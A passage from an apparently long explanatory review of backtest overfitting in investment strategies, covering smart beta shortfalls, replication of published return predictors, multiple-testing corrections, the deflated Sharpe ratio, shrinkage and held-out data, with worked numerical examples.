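A shortfall after launch could come from selection, trading costs, market change or crowding, where too many investors have bought the same assets.

Costs are the easiest explanation to rule out. Huang and colleagues used index returns for both periods, which include no trading costs or fees, and Liu also used returns before costs for both. Investors' actual losses were therefore larger than these falls. In the smart beta study, using the funds' own returns after fees lowers the alpha after listing from −0.44% to −0.87%.

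Market change is harder to separate from selection. If cheap shares do badly for a decade, every strategy that buys them will disappoint, even if its backtest was sound. Huang and colleagues therefore compared each index with the oldest index of the same type, such as a newer value index with an established one, because a bad decade for cheap shares would hurt both. The newer indexes beat the older ones by 2.74% a year in backtests and trailed them by 0.93% afterwards. The fall was about as large when they used only data from after academics had published the underlying idea, so the decline that often follows publication does not explain it.

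Liu concludes instead that the bank backtests mostly reflected favourable markets before launch. The main evidence is that the coefficient for predicting live returns from backtests fell from 0.137 to 0.034 after Liu subtracted the average return of similar strategies. But Liu rescaled the live returns to 10% volatility only in the first calculation. For a strategy with 4% volatility, omitting the rescaling would by itself shrink the coefficient by more than half. When Liu kept the rescaled returns and controlled for the market benchmark instead, the coefficient hardly changed.

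Liu also sorted the strategies by how well their type had done in the year before launch. Those launched after the weakest years improved by about 0.8 percentage points, while those launched after the strongest lost roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points. Unusually good years therefore tended not to repeat, but this doesn't show that banks waited for good years to launch. Liu also found no sign that banks launched strategies when the strategies themselves were at a peak. The smart beta indexes provide some further evidence against timing. If fund companies had launched after lucky streaks, alpha should have been highest just before listing, but it was 1.21% in the final year before listing, compared with 2.77% over the whole backtest.

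Based on this pattern, Liu proposes that investors lower their expected return by five percentage points for every standard deviation by which a strategy's type has recently beaten its long-run average. A strategy with a 12% backtested return, launched in a strong market, would then have an expected return of about −6%. This adjustment looks too large. The strongest and weakest fifths of a bell curve are about 2.8 standard deviations apart on average, so the observed difference in returns between them supports an adjustment of less than two points per standard deviation.

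Evidence on crowding is thin. Liu found that strategies launched in the same year as many similar ones did not fall further on average. In the smart beta study, alpha fell by 4.16 points for the smaller funds and 2.28 for the larger ones, whereas crowding should have hurt the larger funds more. However, funds that do well attract money, so some may have been large because their performance held up. Neither study measured how much money other investors put into similar strategies.

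The best evidence for selection comes from comparing indexes whose designers had different amounts of freedom. A multi-factor index, for example, can combine cheapness, recent price rises and other characteristics in any proportion, while a value index has fewer options. Huang and colleagues report these average alphas:

| Type of smart beta index | Alpha in the backtest, % a year | Alpha after listing, % a year |
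|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor | 4.11 | −0.79 |
| Value or growth | 1.16 | −0.60 |
| Fund company had much influence on the design | 3.64 | −0.62 |
| Fund company had little influence | 1.51 | −0.18 |
| Tracked by one fund | 3.04 | −0.46 |
| Tracked by several funds | 0.48 | −0.30 |

The backtests differ by up to 3.6 percentage points, but the results after listing differ by at most about 0.6 points. Indexes whose designers had more freedom had much better backtests but no better live performance. Market change could explain this pattern only if it reduced the returns of the flexible indexes much more than those of the others, by almost exactly their extra backtested return. The researchers had no record of how many versions anyone had tried, so they inferred this freedom from the type of index and the company's role in designing it.

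## Do published return predictors hold up after publication?

Many strategies that banks and fund companies sell grew out of academic papers on return predictors. A return predictor is a company characteristic that tends to precede high or low share returns, such as a low share price relative to the company's assets. To test one, researchers rank companies by the characteristic, then simulate buying the shares at the favourable end of the ranking and selling short (borrowing and selling) those at the other end. The difference between the two groups' returns is the predictor's long-short return. Finance journals have published hundreds of predictors, also called anomalies or factors. Researchers who study largely the same predictors disagree about whether most of them hold up.

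### Between the sample and the journal

Academic papers are published several years after their data end, so a predictor's returns can be compared before, between and after those two dates. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 papers and made this comparison. The average long-short return was 0.582% a month in the original samples. It was 0.150 percentage points (26%) lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.337 points (58%) lower after publication.

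The period between the end of a study's sample and its publication averages 56 months. If a predictor looked good partly by luck, its returns should fall once the sample ends, whether or not anyone has read the paper. Investors can trade on the paper only once they know about it, and their trading then moves prices and removes some of the profit. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute the 26% fall before publication to statistical bias, including selection, and the further 32-point fall after publication to trading by readers.

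This inference assumes that nobody trades on a paper before its publication. But papers appeared online about a year before the journal version on average, and some investors presumably read them. Any such trading would make 26% an overestimate of the bias, so McLean and Pontiff call it an upper bound. When they used the online date instead, the results did not change.

The inference also assumes that nothing else reduced the returns, but trading became cheaper and hedge funds more numerous over time. McLean and Pontiff allowed for this by comparing predictors within the same calendar month, and still found a 53% fall after publication. They also found signs that readers traded on the predictors. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares concerned, and short sellers bet more heavily against the shares that the predictor ranked worst.

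The 26% estimate is imprecise because 56 months is a short period. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, put its standard error at about 10 percentage points, so the bias could be anything from roughly zero to 46%. Returns stayed as high as before for the first 12 months after the samples ended and fell only later. Any part of the returns that was due to luck should have disappeared immediately, although one year of returns is too noisy to be conclusive.

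### The case that most predictors fail

In *Replicating Anomalies*, Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) tested 452 anomalies and found that 65% did not reach a t-statistic of 1.96. Among those based on "trading frictions", mostly measures of how easily a share trades, 96% failed. When they raised the threshold to 2.78 to account for the large number of tests, 82% of all the anomalies failed.

Their method treats microcaps differently from most original papers. Microcaps are companies small enough to fall in the bottom fifth of the New York Stock Exchange by market value. They make up about 60% of US listed companies but only 3% of the market's value. A simulation that puts the same amount into every company therefore invests mostly in microcaps, which have the most extreme characteristics and are expensive to trade. Hou and his co-authors weighted companies by market value. They also set the boundaries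 between groups using only New York Stock Exchange companies, so that microcaps could not fill the groups at either end.

Decline after publication does not explain these failures. In the working-paper version of *Replicating Anomalies*, Hou, Xue and Zhang (2017) repeated the tests on the years the original papers had used, and 66% of the 447 anomalies in that version still failed. They were therefore testing whether a result holds when the portfolio is built differently, whereas McLean and Pontiff tested results on new data.

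A pension fund cannot put billions into microcaps, so a predictor that depends on them is of little use to it. If a result appears under one weighting but not another, the researcher may have chosen the weighting that worked. *Replicating and Digesting Anomalies in the Chinese A-share Market* reports an even higher failure rate in a similar test, with 83% of 469 predictors failing on Chinese shares.

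The working paper also estimates what share of published predictors should be real. It assumes that researchers test one real predictor for every two worthless ones and that a test detects a real one 40% of the time. If researchers report honestly, 80% of the significant results are real. If they present half of their insignificant results as significant, only 40% are. The lower estimate depends on the assumed half, which is a guess.

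Chen and Zimmermann argue that microcaps account for only about a third of the failures, because 43% of the anomalies still failed when Hou and colleagues put microcaps back in. They say many of the 452 anomalies were never successes. By their count, the original papers had clearly shown statistical significance for only about 26% of them. The rest include variations that Hou and colleagues created, for example by holding the same shares for one, six or twelve months.

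### From 35% to 82%

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, started from the 35% of anomalies that passed Hou and colleagues' test and changed the test one step at a time:

| Change to the test | Share of predictors that pass |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' result | 35% |
| More years, 15 more predictors and different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Leave out predictors that the original papers had not found significant | 61.3% |
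| Test alpha instead of the raw return | 82.4% |
| Add a standard correction for testing many predictors | 75.6% |
| Replace that correction with a Bayesian model | 82.4% |

Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that may use similar strategies. The pass rate in their paper had reached 82.4% before they applied the Bayesian model it is best known for. Nearly all of the increase came from portfolio construction and the switch to alpha, which each added about 21 points.

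The switch to alpha matters most for predictors that favour low-risk shares. A portfolio based on such a predictor buys steady companies and sells short volatile ones, so it tends to lose when the market rises, as it has over the long run. Its raw return may be close to zero even if the steady companies earned much more than expected for their low risk. An investor can cancel the market exposure by also holding an index fund, so alpha better measures what the predictor adds to her portfolio. But where the original paper claimed a high raw return, a test of alpha checks a different claim. Switching to alpha also does not always lower the failure rate. In the Chinese study, the rate rose slightly, from 83.4% to 84.2%.

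Jensen and colleagues also tested the predictors separately on companies of different sizes. The pass rate was 77% for the largest companies, 80% for the next group, 86% for both small companies and microcaps, and 68% for the very smallest. This suggests that most predictors do not depend on microcaps.

The pass rates differ so widely partly because a pass-or-fail test exaggerates moderate differences in returns. Chen and Zimmermann report that weighting companies by market value reduces the average predictor's return by about 35%. A real predictor with an average t-statistic of 2.5 before that change would pass the 1.96 hurdle 71% of the time. If its return fell by 35% and its volatility stayed the same, its average t-statistic would be 1.6 and it would pass only 37% of the time, about half as often.

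Neither camp subtracts trading costs from these returns. A predictor can pass every test in the table and still be unprofitable.

### How shrinkage works

The Bayesian model corrects for luck by shrinkage, which means moving each estimate towards a value that seemed likely beforehand. Jensen and colleagues start from zero. Suppose predictors' true alphas vary around zero with variance τ², and an estimate from *T* periods of data has an error variance of σ² ÷ *T*. The best guess of a predictor's true alpha is then κ times its estimate, where

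κ = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ² ÷ *T*).

For example, suppose a predictor earns an alpha of 10% a year for ten years, and that true alphas vary across predictors about as much as the error in a ten-year estimate. Then κ is ½, and the best guess of its true alpha is 5%. If it earns 5% a year over the next ten years, its 20-year average is 7.5%. With twice the data, κ rises to ⅔, so the best guess is still 5%. The return has halved, as the model predicted. Jensen and colleagues therefore argue that a lower return after publication does not by itself show that the original finding was wrong.

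Their model is hierarchical, so it also moves each estimate towards those of related predictors. It sorts 153 predictors into 13 themes, such as value and momentum. The model lowers the estimate for a predictor that did well while others in its theme did badly. If the others also did well, the estimate becomes more precise and therefore easier to distinguish from zero. In the US data, the extra precision and the shrinkage happened to cancel out, so the pass rate stayed at 82.4%.

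Shrinkage depends on τ, the spread of true returns. If most of researchers' ideas are worthless, τ is small and even an impressive result deserves little trust. Chen and Zimmermann estimated τ from the t-statistics of 207 published predictors. If all of these predictors were worthless and journals published every result above 2, only about one in 700 would exceed 4. Instead, 74 of the 207 did, and 26 exceeded 6. In the best fit, τ was three times as large as the noise, which gives κ = 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. A published t-statistic of 3 would then shrink to 2.7.

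More elaborate models by three separate teams imply that publication bias accounts for 10–15% of reported returns. Chen and Zimmermann use about 12%. Since returns eventually fall by about half after publication, they attribute the other 38 percentage points of the decline to real changes in the market, including trading by people who read the research.

This also explains how researchers can disagree about whether most findings are "false". Harvey, Liu and Zhu claimed in 2016 that most are, after finding that many published predictors failed t-statistic hurdles of around 3. But a predictor that fails a strict hurdle may still be real. Using Harvey, Liu and Zhu's statistical model, Chen and Zimmermann calculated that only 6.3% of published predictors have a true return of zero.

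A mechanical search for strategies gives a rough check that does not depend on which results journals publish. About 5% of worthless strategies have t-statistics above 2 or below -2. If 20% of the strategies in a search do, at most a quarter of those can be due to luck. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022) likewise finds that at least 75% of claimed findings are true, and raises this to 91% with better data. However, searches that weight companies by market value have found between 10% and 20% of strategies beyond these thresholds, and at 10% the minimum share of true findings would drop to half. A finding also counts as true if its expected return is above zero, even if that return is too small to cover trading costs.

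### Is the bias really only 12%?

Returns from before the original samples suggest that 12% may be too low. Chen and Zimmermann cite work by Linnainmaa and Roberts showing that these returns were also about half as large as those in the samples. Trading by readers cannot explain the difference, because nobody could have traded in the 1950s on a paper from the 1990s.

Jensen and colleagues found a similar shortfall. Under their model, each extra percentage point of alpha in the original sample should go with about 0.9 points in other periods, but the actual figure was 0.57 for years before the sample and 0.26 for years after it. Trading by people who had read the research could explain the low figure for later years, but not the one for earlier years. Still, 83% of the predictors had positive alphas in the earlier data, which would be very unlikely if most were worthless.

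Chen and Zimmermann reply that markets worked differently in earlier decades. This may be true, but selection would still be a problem. If different predictors work in different eras, a researcher who searches data from 1963 to 1990 will tend to find the ones that suited those years. The returns were real, so they have high t-statistics and shrinkage barely reduces them, but they do not last. Backtest overfitting includes both this kind of selection and selection for luck, and the 12% covers only luck.

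The later decline is just as hard to separate into its causes. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) found that returns fell by about 60% of their original level after 2004, when trading had become cheaper and information spread faster. Once they allowed for this, most predictors showed no further fall after their samples ended. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a further fall of more than 25%, and McLean and Pontiff's comparison within calendar months suggests that there was one.

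*Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that publication year alone explains 30% of the variation in the share of its Sharpe ratio that a predictor loses. That loss was five percentage points larger for each later year of publication. This could be because investors now put more money into newly published predictors or because later researchers had to search harder through the same data. Predictors that took more steps to calculate also lost more, as would be expected from overfitting. The more complex bank strategies followed the same pattern.

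The optimistic figures apply only to predictors that rank companies against one another, not to those that forecast when the whole stock market will rise. Chen and Zimmermann looked at 21 market predictors that had worked in the original papers' simulations, which used only information available at the time. In a later replication, only ten had the right sign, and only six were significant at the conventional level. Chen and Zimmermann conclude that publication bias may be a major problem for market predictors.

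### Does a good explanation help?

Authors often explain why a predictor works. They may say that the companies it favours are riskier, so investors demand a higher return for holding their shares, or that investors misjudge these companies. Many researchers expect a predictor with a sound explanation to last longer than one found by searching the data without a theory.

Chen and colleagues compared published predictors with ratios found by a blind search. They combined 242 items, such as inventories, debt and market value, into 29,315 ratios without asking whether any of them made sense. For each of about 200 published predictors, they selected the ratios with t-statistics above 2 over the years the original paper had studied, which gave roughly 6,000 ratios per predictor. After the samples ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the ratios kept 51%.

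In data from 1963 to 1980, the blind search's 20 strongest results all involved subjects that appear in the academic literature, such as companies' investment, new shares and debt, and growth in inventories. Academics did not publish several of these until decades later. The returns on these 20 did not decline on average from 1981 to 2004, but after 2004 they were only 40% as large as in 1963 to 1980.

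One objection is that academics may have found predictors better than the ratios, but readers removed the advantage by trading on the published predictors and not on the ratios. But the ratios also matched the published predictors over the first five years after the samples ended, and most of that period was before publication. The match also raises a problem for McLean and Pontiff, because unpublished ratios declined about as much as published predictors. Readers may have affected both, because someone trading on a published predictor often buys the same shares that a similar ratio would select.

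Predictors explained by risk held up no better than the others and may have done worse. Of 199 predictors, the original papers attributed 36 to risk and 117 to investors' mistakes, and were unclear about the other 46. Returns on the risk-based predictors fell by 71%, compared with 42% for the rest, although the gap is only marginally significant. In theory, publicity should not have reduced the extra return if it was payment for a lasting risk. Among predictors backed by mathematical models, those with more elaborate models did worse, but only 25 had any model and only six had the most elaborate kind.

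Blind search did fail completely on one set of data, the letters in companies' ticker symbols (the short codes that identify shares on an exchange). Chen and colleagues built 3,160 portfolios from these letters. One might, for example, buy every company whose symbol starts with A and sell short every company whose symbol starts with B. The portfolios with t-statistics above 2 earned about zero afterwards. Portfolios built from accounting ratios, with equally good records, kept half their returns.

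Economic reasoning was useful in choosing what to search, although anyone could have guessed that a company's accounts are a better guide to its future than its ticker symbol. Once an accounting ratio had a good record, a published explanation added almost nothing to the case for it. This is less surprising if researchers found the result first and then looked for a reason, because a high return is easy to explain as either compensation for risk or a mistake by investors. The comparison covers papers published from 1973 to 2016 and does not separate explanations written before the test from those written afterwards.

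An explanation is more credible if it also correctly predicts something else. If predictors work because investors make mistakes, profits should last longer in shares that are costly or risky to trade, since fewer people are able to correct the mistakes. McLean and Pontiff tested this with five measures of trading difficulty and an index combining them. On all six, post-publication returns were higher for predictors concentrated in hard-to-trade shares, and five of the differences were statistically significant.

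## How does the deflated Sharpe ratio correct for the number of trials?

A strategy picked from a hundred candidates needs a better record than one tested alone. The simplest corrections start from each strategy's p-value, the chance that a worthless strategy would produce a result at least as far from zero. A t-statistic of about 2 corresponds to a p-value of 5%.

### Bonferroni and false-discovery control

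The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. If a researcher tests 100 worthless strategies and accepts only those with p-values below 0.05%, her chance of accepting even one is at most 100 × 0.05%, or 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection but is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

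Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, compare these methods on six strategies, five of which would pass at the 5% level if tested alone:

| Original p-value | After Bonferroni | After Holm | After false-discovery control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0050 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0090 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0450 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
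| 0.0600 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.060 |

One strategy passes after Bonferroni, two after Holm and four after false-discovery control. False-discovery control limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted strategies, instead of the chance of making any false finding. Suppose the researcher accepts every strategy with a p-value up to 0.0135. If all six were worthless, she would accept an average of 6 × 0.0135, or 0.081, of them. She has accepted four, so about 2% of those should be false. Harvey and Liu multiply this share by a safety factor of 2.45, which makes the method valid however the strategies are correlated, and get 4.96%.

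They prefer false-discovery control for investing. They say Bonferroni suits a space mission, where one failed part can be a catastrophe, but an asset manager can tolerate a few bad strategies among many. An investor about to put most of her money into one strategy is closer to the space mission.

### The hurdle of 3

In 2016, Harvey, Liu and Zhu counted 316 published factors and concluded that a new factor should need a t-statistic of at least 3. A Bonferroni correction for 316 tests would require 3.78, but they relied mainly on false-discovery control. A t-statistic of 3 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 1.34 on five years of data or 0.67 on twenty.

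The count of 316 leaves out everything researchers tried but did not publish. Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao (2026), in *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?*, therefore avoid assuming a total number of tests. Their method gives a lower bound on the t-statistic hurdle, and they again recommend at least 3.0. They also advocate using the local false discovery rate, the probability that a finding with a particular t-statistic is false.

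Chen (2018), in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?*, argues that more tests do not always call for a higher hurdle. If researchers test 1,000 worthless factors, about 50 will pass by chance with t-statistics above 1.96 or below -1.96, and all of these findings are false. If they also test 1,000 real factors, and 1,000 of the 2,000 pass in total, the 50 false findings are only 5% of those that pass, so 1.96 is high enough. Keeping false findings at or below 5% requires a higher hurdle only if the share of tested factors that are worthless is larger than the share that pass.

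Nobody knows what share of the factors in academic finance are worthless, because most failures stay unpublished. Chen's estimates of that share range from 0% to 70%, and the corresponding hurdles range from 0 to 3.0. Harvey and his co-authors recommend a hurdle of at least 3.0, the top of Chen's range. Chen can give a narrower estimate for published factors, of which he thinks at most 22% are false.

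His objection applies strongly to the academic literature but less to a firm that records every trial, since the firm can count its own failures. If 8 of its 100 trials have t-statistics beyond 1.96 in either direction and luck alone would produce 5, most of the apparent successes could be false, and the firm should raise its hurdle.

### Discounting the reported ratio

Investors often halve the Sharpe ratio of a backtest to allow for overfitting. Harvey and Liu instead calculate the discount. They convert the Sharpe ratio to a t-statistic and then a p-value, correct the p-value for the number of tests, and convert it back to a Sharpe ratio. A Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years, for example, has a p-value of 0.0008. With 200 independent tests, the chance that at least one worthless strategy does this well is 1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰, or about 15%. In a single test, this corrected p-value corresponds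 to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, so the discount is nearly 60%.

The discount is much smaller for stronger results. Harvey and Liu apply it to three well-known strategies, which buy shares with high earnings relative to their price, shares that have recently risen, and low-risk shares:

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | t-statistic | Discount for 10 tests | Discount for 50 tests | Discount for 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
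| High earnings | 0.43 | 2.99 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| Recent rises | 0.67 | 4.70 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Low risk | 0.78 | 7.29 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

The discount is smaller for high t-statistics because the tails of the bell curve get thinner faster and faster. Correcting for 50 tests multiplies a small p-value by about 50, which cuts a t-statistic of 2.99 in half but lowers one of 7.29 only to 6.64. The discount therefore depends on the t-statistic, which grows with the length of the record, and not just on the Sharpe ratio. The low-risk strategy benefits from a record of almost ninety years. With the fifty years available for the other two, its discount for 50 tests would have been about 13%.

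A discounted ratio is the Sharpe ratio that would be as surprising from a single test as the observed ratio is after all the trials. It is not a forecast of the strategy's true ratio, which may be much lower.

### Step one: the chance of beating a benchmark

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, combine a correction for the number of trials with one for returns that do not follow a bell curve. They begin with an earlier statistic of theirs, the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which estimates the probability that a strategy's true ratio exceeds a chosen benchmark. To calculate it, find

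*z* = (*s* − *b*) × √(*T* − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × *s* + (kurtosis − 1) × *s*² ÷ 4).

Here *s* is the measured Sharpe ratio, *b* is the benchmark, and *T* is the number of returns. Both *s* and *b* are per period, not annualized. The probability is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *z*. Skewness is negative when extreme losses are larger or more common than extreme gains. Kurtosis measures how often extreme returns occur and equals 3 for a bell curve.

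In *The Sharp Razor*, López de Prado (2017) gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59. If the returns followed a bell curve, the probability that its true ratio was above zero would be 98.2%. But a few very bad months gave the returns a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2, which lowers the probability to 91.3%. One more year of similar results would raise it to 95.3%.

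The formula can also be solved for the length of record needed. If daily returns follow a bell curve, 95% confidence that the true ratio is above zero takes 10.8 years of data when the measured ratio is 0.5, and 2.7 years when it is 1. Showing that the true ratio is above 1 also takes 2.7 years when the measured ratio is 2, but this last figure rises to five years with monthly returns and moderately bad tails. López de Prado also checked 32 indexes of hedge fund styles over roughly eleven years, and only nine had a ratio above 0.5 with 95% confidence. These lengths apply to a strategy tested alone. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) warns against confusing them with the minimum backtest length, which depends on the number of trials.

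### Step two: the luckiest of *N* trials

The deflated Sharpe ratio compares a strategy's Sharpe ratio with a benchmark, the highest ratio expected from *N* worthless trials. This benchmark is the expected-best formula from earlier multiplied by the standard deviation of the trials' measured Sharpe ratios.

Suppose a researcher runs 100 trials on five years of daily returns. The best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.6, the trials' annual ratios have a spread of 0.5, and returns follow a bell curve. Compared with zero, the winner looks almost certain to be good:

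- Its daily ratio is 1.6 ÷ √252, or 0.101.
- With 1,260 returns, *z* is 3.57.
- The probability is 99.98%.

The expected best of 100 trials is 2.53 standard deviations above average, so the threshold is an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.53 × 0.5, or about 1.27. Against this threshold, *z* is only 0.75 and the probability is 77%. To reach 95%, the winner would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 2.0.

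The result is sensitive to most of the inputs:

| Change to the example | Threshold | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 | 77% |
| 20 trials | 0.95 | 93% |
| 1,000 trials | 1.63 | 48% |
| 1 million trials | 2.43 | 3% |
| Spread of 0.25 | 0.63 | 98% |
| Spread of 0.75 | 1.90 | 25% |
| Ten years of data, same spread | 1.27 | 85% |
| Ten years of data, spread of 0.39 | 0.98 | 97% |
| Skewness of −2 and kurtosis of 20 | 1.27 | 75% |

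The two ten-year rows differ because the spread across trials should normally shrink as more data reduces the luck in each one. Skewness and kurtosis matter less here than in the hedge fund example because the formula multiplies them by the daily Sharpe ratio, which is small.

### Counting the trials

A researcher who ran 1,000 trials but reports only 20 can raise her deflated Sharpe ratio from 48% to 93%. Even an honest researcher may not know what to count, because it is hard to tell which looks at the data amount to tests (*Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, 2019). For example, *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) searched 901 rules for trading PepsiCo against Coca-Cola shares. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 42%. The calculation left out the Covid-19 period, and the count of 901 does not include the decision to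 exclude it.

Software can solve part of the problem by recording trials automatically. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), every candidate strategy has to pass through the same evaluation function, so the trial ledger is complete for that search, but the ledger cannot include what people had already learned from the same prices.

Measuring the spread can be just as hard. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) recorded 545 trials, but most produced measures other than Sharpe ratios, such as the correlation between forecasts and returns. It therefore used the theoretical error of a single Sharpe ratio as the spread. With only 139 test days, this gave a daily Sharpe ratio threshold of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and none of its strategies came close. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) estimated the spread from seven variants because the others could not be rerun. A spread estimated from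 seven independent trials is typically off by nearly 30%. In the worked example, errors of up to that size would put the deflated ratio anywhere from 47% to 94%. When the history of trials is incomplete, *QuantCortex* (2026) reports ordinary statistics instead and states that they apply only to the strategies studied.

When trials are correlated, counting every near-copy of a rule overstates the scope for luck. Bailey and colleagues suggested estimating the effective number of trials with principal component analysis, which finds how many independent patterns account for most of the variation in returns. A later method groups similar strategies into clusters and counts the clusters. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) used this method to reduce 2,304 trials to nine. The chosen strategy had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 against a threshold of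 0.11, which gave a deflated Sharpe ratio of 40%. Counting all 2,304 trials, with the same spread of Sharpe ratios, would have given about 2%.

Whether to reduce the count depends on how the trials overlap. Suppose every pair of 100 trials has a correlation of 0.75. Their measured ratios then spread only half as widely as those of independent trials, which already halves the threshold. Reducing the count as well would correct for the same overlap twice. But if the 100 trials are five copies each of 20 independent strategies, the spread is about as wide as for independent trials, and the right count is 20. The PepsiCo example looks more like the first case. Its threshold must have been only slightly above 0.28 despite the 901 rules, so their ratios must have been close together. Whoever runs a search can also exploit this by adding near-identical trials, which narrow the spread and lower the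 threshold.

### What does 77% mean?

The 77% in the worked example is one minus a p-value. If the strategy's true Sharpe ratio were exactly 1.27, it would produce a measured ratio of 1.6 or more 23% of the time. Bailey and López de Prado call the 77% a probability, but it is not the probability that the strategy is good.

Shrinkage, which the previous section applied to published predictors, gives a better guess of the true ratio. Over five years, luck contributes a variance of 0.2 to the measured ratios. The total variance is 0.5², or 0.25, so a fifth of it reflects real differences between the strategies. If the trials are independent and their true ratios average zero, the best guess for the winner is a fifth of 1.6, or 0.32. Under the same assumptions, its true ratio has about a 95% chance of being above zero and almost no chance of being above 1.27.

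The deflated Sharpe ratio and shrinkage also respond in opposite ways to a wider spread in the trials' Sharpe ratios. If the spread were 0.75 instead of 0.5, the deflated Sharpe ratio would fall from 77% to 25%, because the formula treats all of the spread as luck. But over five years, luck alone would produce a spread of only about 0.45. The rest would have to come from real differences between the strategies, so shrinkage would raise the best guess of the true Sharpe ratio from 0.32 to about 1.0. A low deflated value is therefore weak evidence against a strategy when the trials differ by much more than luck would explain.

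The deflated Sharpe ratio is also stricter than it appears as a test for worthless strategies. The winner in the worked example passes a Bonferroni test at the 5% level, because its one-sided p-value of 0.018% multiplied by 100 trials is 1.8%, but it fails if the deflated ratio must reach 95%. If all 100 trials were independent and worthless, about one search in 700 would produce a winner with a deflated ratio above 95%, while one in 20 would produce a winner that passes Bonferroni. The deflated ratio is stricter because it tests whether the winner's true Sharpe ratio is above a threshold well above zero, whereas Bonferroni tests whether it is above zero.

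### The cost in missed discoveries

A strict test also rejects good strategies. An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.6 is close to that of the US stock market and would be useful to many investors, but it takes (2 ÷ 0.6)², or about eleven years, before a strategy with that true ratio has even odds of reaching a t-statistic of 2. Waiting until the odds are 80% takes 22 years. Corrections for the number of trials make this worse:

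| Test | t-statistic needed | Years for even odds of passing | Chance of passing with five years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, one trial | 2 | 11 | 25% |
| Hurdle of 3 | 3 | 25 | 5% |
| Bonferroni, 100 trials | 3.3 | 30 | 3% |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio above 95%, 100 trials | 4.2 | 48 | 0.2% |

The last row assumes that the spread between trials is entirely due to luck. If the true Sharpe ratios differed enough to keep the spread at 0.5 regardless of the amount of data, the threshold would stay at 1.27, and a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 would look worse as its record grew.

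How strict the test should be therefore depends on whether it is worse to accept a bad strategy or reject a good one. A pension fund considering a large investment in one product can use a test that rejects many good products, because it can always buy an index fund instead. A firm choosing which ideas to research for another year has little money at stake, so it loses more by rejecting good ideas than by accepting bad ones.

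### Pav's alternative

Pav (2019), in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*, instead asks how surprising a strategy's measured Sharpe ratio is, given that the strategy came first. When trials are independent, the calculation uses only the Sharpe ratios of the winner and the runner-up. The p-value is the chance that a worthless strategy would beat the winner's ratio, divided by the chance that it would beat the runner-up's.

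If the winner has a Sharpe ratio of 1.6 on five years of data and the runner-up has 1.5, the p-value is about 43%, because a worthless strategy that got past 1.5 would often get past 1.6 too. If the runner-up has 1.0, the p-value is 1.4%. The method therefore works well when one strategy is much better than the rest and badly when many are about equally good, as Pav's simulations confirmed. A firm that tried twenty versions of a sound idea could find that none passed.

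For correlated trials, the method also uses the winner's correlation with each of the others. The Bonferroni correction rejects too many good strategies when trials tend to rise and fall together, and Pav also offers a simpler fix for this. With many trials, the fix amounts to dividing the winner's lead over the average trial by √(1 − correlation), which doubles the lead when the correlation is 0.75.

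### A reporting standard

*Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) proposes a reporting standard under which researchers would give the statistical significance of each Sharpe ratio, correct that significance for the number of trials, and consider the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a strategy that really is good. The paper also derives an approximate formula for the error in a Sharpe ratio when returns are both non-normal and correlated over time. A companion paper by the same three, *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, adds Bayesian false-discovery rates, which estimate the probability that a strategy that passed the test is worthless.

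No formula can reveal how many trials a seller has concealed. *A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019) argued that researchers should disclose the results they discarded, and showed how to do so for a real strategy. An investor who sees only the winning strategy can still calculate how many trials it would take to produce its record by luck. For example, the best of about 3,300 independent trials of worthless strategies would be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 1.6 on five years of data.

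## Can held-out data or resampling settle the matter?

An investor who cannot check how many trials a seller ran can ask for a test on data the seller set aside, called a holdout. The seller might design a strategy on prices from 2005 to 2022, for example, and then run it once on 2023 and 2024. If she knew nothing about those two years and uses them only once, the result has no selection bias, however many strategies she tried on the earlier data.

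### How a reserved period wears out

Suppose the strategy loses money in the reserved years. The researcher adds a filter, then changes a window, testing on the same years after each change. By the tenth version, the researcher is using the reserved years to choose the strategy, so they have become in-sample data. If all ten versions are worthless and independent, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of 1.09 on average over the two reserved years, and there is a 21% chance that at least one will reach a t-statistic of 2.

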